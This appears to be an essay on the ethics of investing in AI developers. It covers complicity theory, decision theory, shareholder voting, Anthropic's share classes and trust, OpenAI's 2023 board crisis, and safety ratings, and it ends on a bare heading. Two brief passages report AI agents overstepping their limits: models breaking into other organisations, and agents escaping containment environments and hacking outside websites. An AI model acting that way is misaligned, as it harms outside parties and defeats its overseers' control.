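- Miriam is inclined to pacifism but does research in a university laboratory on technology that the military will probably use for weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project that the Defense Department is paying for.

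Kutz's chapter on shareholders, *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, begins "Participation means implication". But some ways of owning a share look more like participation than others.

A founding backer like Jaan Tallinn cannot easily say that he only owns the stock, because he gave the founders money to build models. An IPO buyer also gives money to the company and will usually profit only if it succeeds. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq in the morning and sells them in the afternoon is trading a claim on the company's profits, and would trade shares in a supermarket chain just as willingly. A saver in an index fund may own Anthropic shares without knowing it, and so without intending to join the company's project.

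Judging investors by their intentions can give odd results. Suppose an enthusiast buys ten shares of an AI company on the Nasdaq to be part of the AI revolution, while an index fund buys $5 billion worth because the company is in its index. The fund's manager has no intention about AI, but the fund's purchase might noticeably raise the share price. The enthusiast's purchase has almost no effect, so it would be strange to blame only the enthusiast.

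Another of Kutz's examples suggests that the fund manager could be described as careless. Kutz asks whether the people who committed a bank robbery include a dealer who sold the robber a shotgun without checking his police record. The dealer never meant to rob a bank, but he was careless about a danger he had a duty to check. A manager who chooses a developer's shares without reading the developer's warnings is careless in a similar way. The manager of an index fund has a better excuse, though the trustees who chose the index could have asked what was in it.

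Pauer-Studer raises a different objection to Kutz's claim that Miriam cannot sincerely see her work as separate from the project it serves. She says some people deceive themselves well enough to do so. She proposes asking whether someone's account of their role as harmless makes sense, given the rules and aims of the institution they serve. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS. The test suits professional investors better than savers. A venture investor who chose a developer, sat on its board and urged it to grow faster could not coherently claim to be a neutral supplier of capital, even if they sincerely believed it.

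Nefsky makes a more basic objection in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). She adapts a case from Parfit in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Someone who thinks one pint is useless will not be persuaded by hearing that they would be doing their part, because a useless act does not seem to be part of the rescue. If pouring in the pint counts as taking part because it shows concern, then staying at home with the water and holding up a supportive banner would count too.

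By the same reasoning, someone whose share purchase on the Nasdaq does nothing for Anthropic has not taken part in building its models, whatever they intended.

Nefsky also discusses a proposal by the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren that doesn't depend on intentions. On their view, people take part in a harm when they add to whatever causes it, as drivers add to greenhouse gases, and enough other people add to it too. If a developer's capital leads to harm, IPO buyers add to that capital, and people who buy existing shares do not, except through the share price. Nefsky thinks the proposal seems convincing only because we already assume that adding to the cause does something, which an IPO buyer with six others waiting would deny.

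People who agree that an investor is complicit can still disagree about how much blame the investor deserves. That presumably depends on how serious the wrong is, how much the investor contributed to it, how freely and knowingly they did so, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's aims. All four factors would count heavily against a founding backer who knew a developer was reckless and approved of its recklessness. Only the seriousness of the wrong would count heavily against a nurse who bought ten shares from another shareholder, though her knowledge might too if she had read the prospectus.

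### Holding shares and keeping the profit

When a shareholder sells Anthropic shares, someone else buys them, so selling doesn't reduce the number of shares in private hands the way a gunman's refusal to fire reduces the number of gunmen. Selling lowers the price slightly at most, and it passes the vote to someone who may care less about safety. For anyone who judges actions by their effects, keeping existing shares is therefore easier to defend than buying new ones.

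The view that looks at intentions gives less weight to the difference between buying shares and keeping them. A nurse who inherits ten shares in Anthropic has not chosen to take part in anything. But if she learns what she owns and keeps it because she hopes Anthropic will beat its rivals, she has the same attitude as someone who bought shares for that reason. For a founding backer, by contrast, any wrong lay mostly in the original investment, and selling today would not undo it.

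An investor who holds the shares also keeps the profit. In the discussion about the investor who sold, one commenter thought owning the shares had almost no effect on the companies, but still felt that "choosing to profit from actions that plausibly risk destroying humanity seems wrong", and added that consequentialism does not properly capture this.

Most people accept that someone can owe something because they gained from a wrong, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. A person who innocently inherits a stolen painting should give it back. Similarly, a shareholder might owe the victims of a company's misconduct whatever part of the profit came from it. Someone who accepted Kutz's theory could even argue that ordinary shareholders take part in the stock market and not in the company's decisions, so they are responsible only for these gains.

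If a developer skips some safety tests to release a model early, and its shares rise from $100 to $110 as a result, people who owned the shares throughout gain $10 a share. Someone who then buys at $110 gains nothing from the skipped tests, because the seller has already taken the money. A duty to give up such gains would therefore fall mostly on founders, employees and early backers, including those who have since sold. It would hardly affect people who bought later at the full price, although they would share in the gains from any misconduct after they bought.

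After an extinction there would be nobody to repay, so shareholders could act on a duty of repayment only before it happened. They could, for instance, spend their gains on making a catastrophe less likely, as Tallinn says he does.

### Choosing a policy for everyone like you

Another reply to "someone else would have bought the shares" is that the other buyers may be telling themselves the same thing. Some decision theorists, including proponents of functional decision theory (FDT), think people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do.

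Suppose that N investors are willing to put equal amounts into a company that needs k of them. If N is larger than k, no single refusal matters. But if r of these investors reason alike and all refuse, the company falls short when

r > N − k.

If 12 people are willing to fund a start-up that needs 10, any three who think alike can stop it by declining, though each could truthfully say that others would have invested. To leave shares unsold in Anthropic's IPO, people who reasoned alike would have had to account for about six-sevenths of the orders. A smaller group could only have lowered the price.

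Critics often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. Though he considers his money replaceable, he accepts that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory. He uses the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like oneself. He thought that he and Wei Dai, who had refused to invest in Anthropic, could reasonably count as the same kind of person.

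Dai disagrees, even though the argument supports Dai's own decision. Dai suspects human decisions have very little of the connection the theory needs. People differ in their risk tolerance, spending preferences and views on AI safety, so the group that reasons exactly as one person does might be tiny, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". Dai relies instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

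Another participant argued that FDT can only affect people who also believe in it, so if someone refuses to invest because of FDT, investors who have never heard of the theory will carry on as before. Dai thought that powerful AI systems able to simulate each other might one day coordinate in this way, but that possibility doesn't much help people decide whether to buy shares.

The formula also shows why Tallinn can accept the criticism without regretting the investment. If venture firms would have funded Anthropic anyway, as he believes, then the investors who shared his views were too few to stop it. Had they all refused, the company would still have existed with different owners. The criticism is stronger if he is wrong about the venture firms, or if a joint refusal by investors well known for worrying about AI would have made it harder for Anthropic to recruit.

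A more familiar version of the argument is the question "what if everyone did that?" Parfit saw that the answer depends on how we describe what the person is doing. If everyone funded reckless developers, the result might be terrible. But a buyer could accept a world in which everyone bought shares whenever they knew their purchase would change nothing. Tallinn could describe his policy as investing in AI and spending the gains on safety, and the world would not obviously be worse if every worried investor did the same.

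### Complicity needs a wrong to be complicit in

Pauer-Studer defines moral complicity as taking part in someone else's wrongdoing. So if a developer does nothing wrong by building advanced AI, its investors cannot be complicit, however much money they supplied. Airlines, for example, expose people on the ground to a small risk they never agreed to. Most people think this is acceptable, so they do not regard an airline's shareholders as accomplices when a plane crashes. They might feel differently if the shareholders had known that the airline was skipping inspections.

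People who call investors complicit may mean different things. Some think that nobody should build transformative AI while it carries a serious risk of extinction. On that view every developer is doing wrong, and all investors in these companies face the charge of complicity. Others think that building it is acceptable but that a particular developer tests too little, hides its failures or breaks its promises. An investor in that developer could be complicit in those failings but not in AI development as a whole, and an investor in a more careful company might not be complicit at all.

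The timing matters more for particular failings. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at other organisations before it sold shares to the public. Even if Anthropic was to blame for the break-ins, nobody became an accomplice by buying shares afterwards. Criminal law recognises accessories after the fact, but these are people who help an offender after the crime, for instance to escape. The buyers did, however, have a warning about the kind of accident they might be helping to pay for next.

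A developer can use the same defence as its investors, that someone else would have built the technology anyway. Two more of Parfit's cases help to show when this defence works. In both, X tricks a victim into drinking a poison that will kill painfully within minutes, and Y then kills the victim painlessly. In the first case, Y has no good reason to kill the victim, and Parfit says that Y acts wrongly, as one of two people who together harm the victim. In the second, Y can save another person's life only by doing something that also kills the victim at once, and Y knows that the victim is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks that Y should do it, and that X is the only murderer.

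A developer that joins a race other companies are already running can claim that it is like Y in the second case, because the danger existed without it and joining lets it protect people, for instance by showing others how to build safer models. If that is true, the developer is not part of the group doing harm, and its investors have nothing to be complicit in. If it only speeds up the race or leaves the danger unchanged, it is much closer to Y in the first case, and so are the investors who knowingly funded it.

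Parfit's Y also knows that the victim will die whatever he does, an advantage no developer has. Anthropic does not know that a catastrophe is coming, or that its own work will make one less likely. An investor who relies on this defence must judge both questions with less information than the company has.

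## How much say shareholders have over AI developers

Investors whose money makes no difference to a developer might still influence it as shareholders. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can replace the chief executive. At most AI developers, founders or trustees have the deciding votes, so outside investors' influence depends mostly on what else the company needs from them.

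Shareholders can try to influence a company in several ways:

- They elect directors.
- They put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. In the US most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that passes.
- They meet directors and executives privately, which is much easier for a large shareholder than a small one.
- They sue directors who break their duties.
- They set conditions before investing, such as a seat on the board.
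- They sell their shares, or threaten to.

### Conditions and soft power

Investors usually have the most leverage before they invest. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits at a multiple of what they put in, with any surplus going to its nonprofit parent. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that SoftBank made new funding conditional on removing the cap, which OpenAI did in 2025. SoftBank wanted a larger possible return, but an investor worried about safety could have demanded outside testing at the same point.

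Some of Anthropic's investors also negotiated a say in the company before the IPO. Holders of certain preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, and some decisions could require either that director's approval or 61% of the board's votes, which took at least five directors. Other early investors had less influence. FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares, and according to Wei Dai, a manager would have voted on behalf of the investors invited into the first round.

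An investor can also gain influence without asking for anything. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. He did not want to give the investors any control, but worried that a fund that might invest again has "soft power", because a company hoping for more money finds it harder to refuse requests. He planned to raise as much as Anthropic could without conditions and to resist any that investors asked for later. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

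Investors who want more caution could also use informal influence, but how much they have depends on how badly the company needs cash. Anthropic currently has enough cash to refuse almost any investor, though that may change as its computing bills come due.

### Voting compared with selling

Investors who dislike what a company does can sell its shares or keep them and press for change. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a model where some people are "socially responsible", meaning they give at least a little weight to everyone's welfare.

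The earlier model by Hart and Zingales assigned each shareholder only a fraction of the harm. In this one, shareholders care about all of the harm but still bear only their own fraction of the cost of preventing it. Suppose safeguards would reduce a company's value by c and prevent harm worth d. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company, and gives other people's welfare a weight of λ, votes for the safeguards if

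λ × (d − c) > s × c.

For a shareholder with a tiny stake, the right-hand side is almost zero, so they vote for any safeguards that do more good than they cost, even if λ is very small.

Suppose safeguards would cut Anthropic's value by $10 billion and prevent $30 billion of harm, and every shareholder has a λ of 1%. The net benefit of $20 billion then matters as much to each of them as $200 million of their own money, so only those who own less than 2% of the company would favor the safeguards. Someone who bought 100 shares in the IPO would lose about $75 and vote for them. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, would lose $1.46 billion and vote against them if its shares had votes.

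Selling shares works less well in the model. If 10% of investors refuse to hold polluting companies, fewer than 10% of those companies clean up, because other people buy the cheaper shares. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), a summary of an earlier version, adds that if people are about as socially responsible as they seem in experiments, nobody sells unless the harm is extreme. An AI catastrophe would be extreme, so some people might sell.

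According to published research, voting leads to the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible. If the majority are purely selfish, selling shares is more effective, but neither strategy generally achieves the best outcome.

This is a good argument for keeping shares and voting, but AI developers rarely fit the model. Many voters are fund managers whose fiduciary duty puts financial returns first, so they may vote like the model's selfish investors. Voting also works only if it can change what the company does. Broccardo and colleagues give Facebook as an example of a company where engagement is infeasible, because Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes.

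Their model also leaves out how a divestment campaign affects other people's opinions. They accept that public campaigns are better than votes at changing what selfish people care about, but point out that a campaign can succeed whether or not its goal is good for society.

### Proposals about AI at the largest companies

Shareholders of the big technology companies have voted on AI several times. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a report on the risk that AI would spread misinformation. Similar proposals in 2024 won about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta. At Amazon, about 10% of votes that year favoured a new board committee on AI. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a report on where the company gets its training data.

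The figures for Alphabet and Meta understate support among outside investors. Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull. If he opposed the proposal, at least 42% of the remaining votes were in favour. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Microsoft and Amazon have no such shares, so their investors could have passed the proposals.

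Even if the Microsoft proposal had won a majority, shareholders would have obtained only a report. They give up very little by asking for one, so these results are weak evidence that the same shareholders would vote to delay a profitable model.

Shareholder proposals that fail can still identify a real problem. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Shareholders who voted for the proposals had a financial reason as well as a moral one, though the settlement doesn't prove that the proposals would have prevented the harm.

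Alphabet lists both voting and non-voting shares. The two usually trade at nearly the same price, so investors seem to put little value on votes when they cannot outvote the founders.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The prospectus sets out who holds each class.

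| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

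Amazon and Google get Class N shares in Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Together they own more than a quarter of the company but cannot vote on ordinary matters. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares it sells generally become Class A shares, which carry votes.

The founders' majority comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote, and selling more Class A shares does not dilute that 50.1%. Going by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?*, the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly an eighth of the company. Those shares carry votes too, so outside investors have less than the 49.9% left to Class A. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported that Anthropic warned buyers they could not change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

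Any four of the seven founders decide how to vote the Class F share. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders if no majority of founders agrees. With seven founders, a yes-or-no vote could deadlock only if someone abstained. Deadlock becomes more likely once some founders leave, and ordinary shareholders could then briefly decide a vote.

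The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders' pressure. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

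### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide who fills the other seats. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and it gained the right to elect more as Anthropic raised money.

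In the voting model, a trustee has no stake and so loses nothing by choosing costly safeguards. Trustees therefore have the same good incentives as very small shareholders, but also have real power. However, the model assumes voters care at least slightly about other people, and nobody outside the trust can easily replace a trustee who stops caring.

The trust's power is also indirect. It can choose directors who might act, but it cannot fire Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it has no authority over strategy or daily management. In April 2026 its four choices included his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and a co-founder.

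The trust's position is also not completely secure. Before the IPO, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Anthropic has not published the size of that majority, but its advisers said it would increase over time. Under the new structure, according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. He adds that employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity.

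When the extra votes held by Anthropic's founders expire, its board will split into three groups that serve overlapping three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies have long used such boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at once. Ordinary shareholders will therefore still find it hard to change the board.

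### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The public cannot enforce this requirement because, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, neither the company's public purpose nor the effect of its conduct on outsiders gives directors a duty to them.

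Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. Going public therefore lowered the threshold for suing Anthropic from 2% of its shares, worth about $22 billion at the IPO price, to $2 million worth. About 240 people with 100 shares each could meet it together.

Winning a lawsuit against the directors would be much harder. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Suppose Anthropic released a model after its own safety staff had asked for another month of tests. If the directors had read the staff's report and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk, a court would probably accept their decision. It would probably also accept a decision to wait,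 even if waiting cost shareholders billions. Misjudging that balance is also not disloyalty or bad faith, unless a director has a conflict of interest or the company's charter provides otherwise, so it is difficult to win damages from directors personally.

Delaware's rules thus allow directors to act carefully but do little to make them do so. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic similarly explained that the legal form alone was not enough for the problems it expected.

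At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement of how it has promoted its public purpose and which standards it used to measure progress. The directors choose those standards, and the law does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone check it.

### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power in 2023. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled the business. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them its mission came before profit. On November 17, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and learned of the decision only moments before.

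Microsoft and venture investors led by Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept. The board gave in on November 22 and reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

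Many of those employees owned valuable OpenAI shares, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes, so they had a financial reason to save the company in addition to any loyalty to Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, describes Microsoft as an "investor-supplier" and the staff as irreplaceable. Microsoft had influence because it could hire nearly everyone who knew how to build OpenAI's models. An investor with only money, large or small, could not have threatened to do that.

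The board's motives are uncertain, though the episode is often told as a victory of profit over safety. Fried and Reiter say that concern about safety was apparently at least part of the reason, and that personal conflicts may also have mattered. The episode does show that directors who can legally ignore investors may still be unable to run the company without the support of investors and staff. Anthropic's investors called its general counsel, Brian Israel, to ask if the same could happen there, and he told them it could not.

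OpenAI has since restructured its business, which is now also a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation, which succeeded the nonprofit, appoints all of its directors. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. When OpenAI announced the structure in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26%, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. Microsoft therefore had about 36% of the non-Foundation shares, enough to block any removal if votes matched ownership. The Foundation can also choose the replacement for any director who is removed, so the removal power gives other shareholders little control over the board.

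OpenAI's charter gives investors less protection than Anthropic's in decisions about safety and security, because OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, while Anthropic's may weigh profit against it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model. If the committee fails to act when it should, the attorneys general of Delaware and California may be able to intervene, so someone worried about OpenAI might achieve more by writing to them than by buying its shares.

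### A shield against both kinds of shareholder

Founders and trustees with more votes than public shareholders can turn down a profitable but dangerous product without losing their jobs. But the same votes protect them from shareholders who think they are taking too many risks. When New York City's comptroller asked Anthropic to pause its IPO, he could not threaten to vote out the directors. Public pension funds had complained about management's control of SpaceX, which rests mostly with Elon Musk. Anthropic divides control among seven founders and a trust, so at least no one person can change the company's course alone.

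Critics often say that mission guardians such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also do too much and damage their own cause. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, had agreed to let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company selling their ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response. Unilever then gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

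Fried and Reiter argue that the OpenAI board's actions in 2023 also defeated their own purpose. Altman stayed, and some of the people most concerned about safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should want a way to remove guardians. Their warning is reasonable but based on very few cases, as they count only three companies that have ever combined investors with guardians of this kind. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI's directors might have failed because they had too little power over the staff and Microsoft, in which case letting investors remove guardians would make the problem worse.

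Whether shielding a developer from its shareholders makes AI safer depends on who would control the company otherwise. If Anthropic's public shareholders could elect its board, fund managers would cast a large part of the votes, and many of them must put financial returns first. I think that board would probably be less cautious than one chosen by the trust. In that case, safety-minded shareholders would be worse off despite gaining a vote. The reverse would be true at a developer whose founder cared less about safety than its investors did, and the same share structure would protect that founder too.

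A company could try to separate the two kinds of pressure, for instance by letting ordinary shareholders vote to strengthen its safety rules but never to weaken them. Rivals could abuse that power by buying shares to slow the company down, and people would disagree about whether a given rule made anyone safer. OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore profit on safety matters has fewer of these problems, though it still leaves the directors to decide what safety requires.

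### Buying shares without a say

Blame usually requires some control. Someone who buys Class A shares cannot choose Anthropic's chief executive, delay its models or win a shareholder vote. It would be unfair to blame that person for each of the company's later decisions in the way one might blame a director who voted for it.

But the buyer did control the decision to buy. Suppose someone lends a van to an acquaintance, agrees never to ask where it goes, and the acquaintance uses it in a robbery. The lender had no control over the route but did choose to lend the van on those terms. Whether the lender deserves blame depends on what they knew about the acquaintance and how easily they could have refused.

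Buyers in Anthropic's IPO knew they were giving up a say in the company, because the terms were on the cover of the prospectus. Most of their responsibility therefore shifts to the decision to buy. Without a vote, they can't later correct a bad judgement about the founders, so they need better reasons to trust them at the start. A saver whose index fund bought the shares made no such judgement, and controls neither the purchase nor a vote.

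The argument that having no vote reduces responsibility is weakest for investors with other forms of influence. Most of Amazon's shares in Anthropic are non-voting, but Amazon could still make demands because it sells Anthropic computing power that Anthropic cannot easily replace. The shareholders whom Anthropic asked to approve extra votes for its founders also had real power, at least briefly. Those who agreed may have believed that the founders would be more careful than the stock market. That is a respectable reason, but shareholders who approved the arrangement cannot then cite it to reduce their own responsibility.

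Small shareholders can still use their votes after buying. A large protest vote might embarrass the founders even though it could not defeat them.

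## How far an outsider can judge a developer's values and judgement

Shareholders who cannot outvote a developer's founders have to rely on the founders' judgement. Investors who say they are backing a careful developer rely on it even more. They need to know whether the developer's leaders mean what they say about the dangers of AI, are competent enough to reduce them, and will keep acting on their good intentions under competitive pressure.

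A developer can fail on any one of these. Suppose an investor is 90% confident that a company's leaders are sincere, 70% confident that they are competent if sincere, and 50% confident that they will stay careful under pressure if they are both. The chance that the company deserves the investor's trust is then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315,

or about 32%. Meeting the founders and liking them mostly helps with the first number.

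There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's concern about AI is sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to get regulation that suited the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, drawing on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". One journalist's impression is weak evidence on its own, but some of Anthropic's harshest critics share it. The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that its employees are genuinely worried, but thinks this makes matters worse, because a worried company that builds AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

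Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, also vouched for his colleagues' sincerity. In the statement that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well, but race because they don't expect anyone else to act responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the danger. A critic has little reason to exaggerate a company's sincerity, so this is better evidence than anything Anthropic could publish about itself. It is also a worrying sign about competition, since by his account sincere people have already persuaded themselves to race.

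Sincere people can also be bad at the job. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that leading developers' AI agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them and hacked into outside websites. But such incidents are hard to compare between companies, because a developer that looks for failures and reports them will seem worse than one that does neither.

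### Why a safety pledge tells so little

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds that a company is careful by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if careful ÷ chance of the evidence if careless)

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful, which is odds of 1 to 1. Of careful firms, 95% publish safety pledges, but so do 70% of careless ones, because a pledge costs little to write. Taking some expensive precaution, such as holding back a profitable model, is something that 40% of careful firms do and only 5% of careless ones. With these invented numbers, the investor should conclude:

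| What the firm does | If careful | If careless | Chance that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a pledge | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Publishes no pledge | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Takes the costly precaution | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Does not take it | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| Publishes a pledge but does not take the precaution | 57% | 66.5% | 46% |

(The last row assumes that, among careful firms and among careless ones, publishing a pledge makes the precaution neither more nor less likely.)

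The lack of a pledge is strong evidence against a company, even though having one barely helps its case. More pledges don't help much either. Five would raise the figure to 82% if each were independent evidence, but a company that publishes one document usually publishes the others too, in which case all five together justify little more than the original 58%.

The costly precaution is informative only because careless firms rarely take it. The economist Michael Spence made a similar point about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches nothing, as long as able people find it easier to get. If looking safe helps a developer sell to banks and recruit researchers, careless firms have a reason to take precautions too. If 30% of them did, the precaution would raise the chance that a firm is careful to only 57%, slightly less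 than the pledge did.

Some public statements don't help an investor choose between developers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a senior figure at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The statement may well influence the government, but leaders of all these companies signed it, so it doesn't show an investor how they differ.

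### What the ratings measure

Investors who lack the time or expertise to investigate a developer can use ratings. The best known come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

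*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), takes a narrower measure, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, from the data they train on to how people use their models. The companies fell into three groups, with average scores of 78, 36 and 15. None of the developers below was in the top group.

| Developer | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, existential safety | Transparency Index group |
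|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Middle |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Middle |
| Google | C | D | Middle |
| Meta | D+ | F | Middle |
| Alibaba | D- | F | Middle |
| xAI | F | F | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Middle |
| Mistral | F | F | Bottom |

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI scored 2.28, only 0.02 short of a C+, and Anthropic scored 2.66, only 0.04 short of a B-. Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI on governance, with a B against a C, but the two companies tied on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. These grades therefore give an investor worried only about extinction little reason to prefer Anthropic.

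The experts graded against absolute standards, and even the leaders did badly on existential safety. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". An investor who wants to back the best of the available developers can take some comfort from the index, but much less if the question is whether the best is good enough.

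The institute acknowledges that it could not check the companies' claims or tell how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Only five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). That might excuse a low mark for monitoring users, but a developer of open models can still publish a plan for handling dangerous models.

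The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to publish. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the exercise. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic did not prepare one, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

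Disclosure also doesn't show that a model is safe. IBM scored 95, the highest in the transparency index's history, but a company could fully describe a dangerous model. DeepSeek discloses about as much as some of its American rivals and still failed the safety index.

Ratings of companies' social conduct have similar problems. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Differences in how the agencies measured the same thing explained 56% of the divergence, differences in what they covered explained 38%, and differences in weighting explained 6%. An agency's overall opinion of a company also seemed to influence its scores on particular topics.

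The two AI indexes differ mainly in what they cover, so their disagreement about DeepSeek is not surprising. The institute keeps the safety index reviewers' individual grades confidential, so it is harder to know how much they disagreed with each other. Anthropic led in five of the index's six areas. It may be better in nearly all of them, or reviewers who thought well of it may have given it the benefit of the doubt throughout.

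Some critics would focus on different harms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic's safety policy has always concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harms of current models, such as those caused by ordinary errors. The safety index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work. An investor who wants to know whether Anthropic is careful should therefore first decide which harms to consider.

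Some ratings test the models rather than the company's paperwork. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models behave very differently when they act on their own, with open models doing worst. It is harder for a company to do well on such tests through good writing, but the results cannot predict how it will treat its next model.

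Neither index rates Microsoft, and the safety index leaves out Amazon. Their shareholders have to judge them on other evidence.

### System cards, outside testers and people who leave

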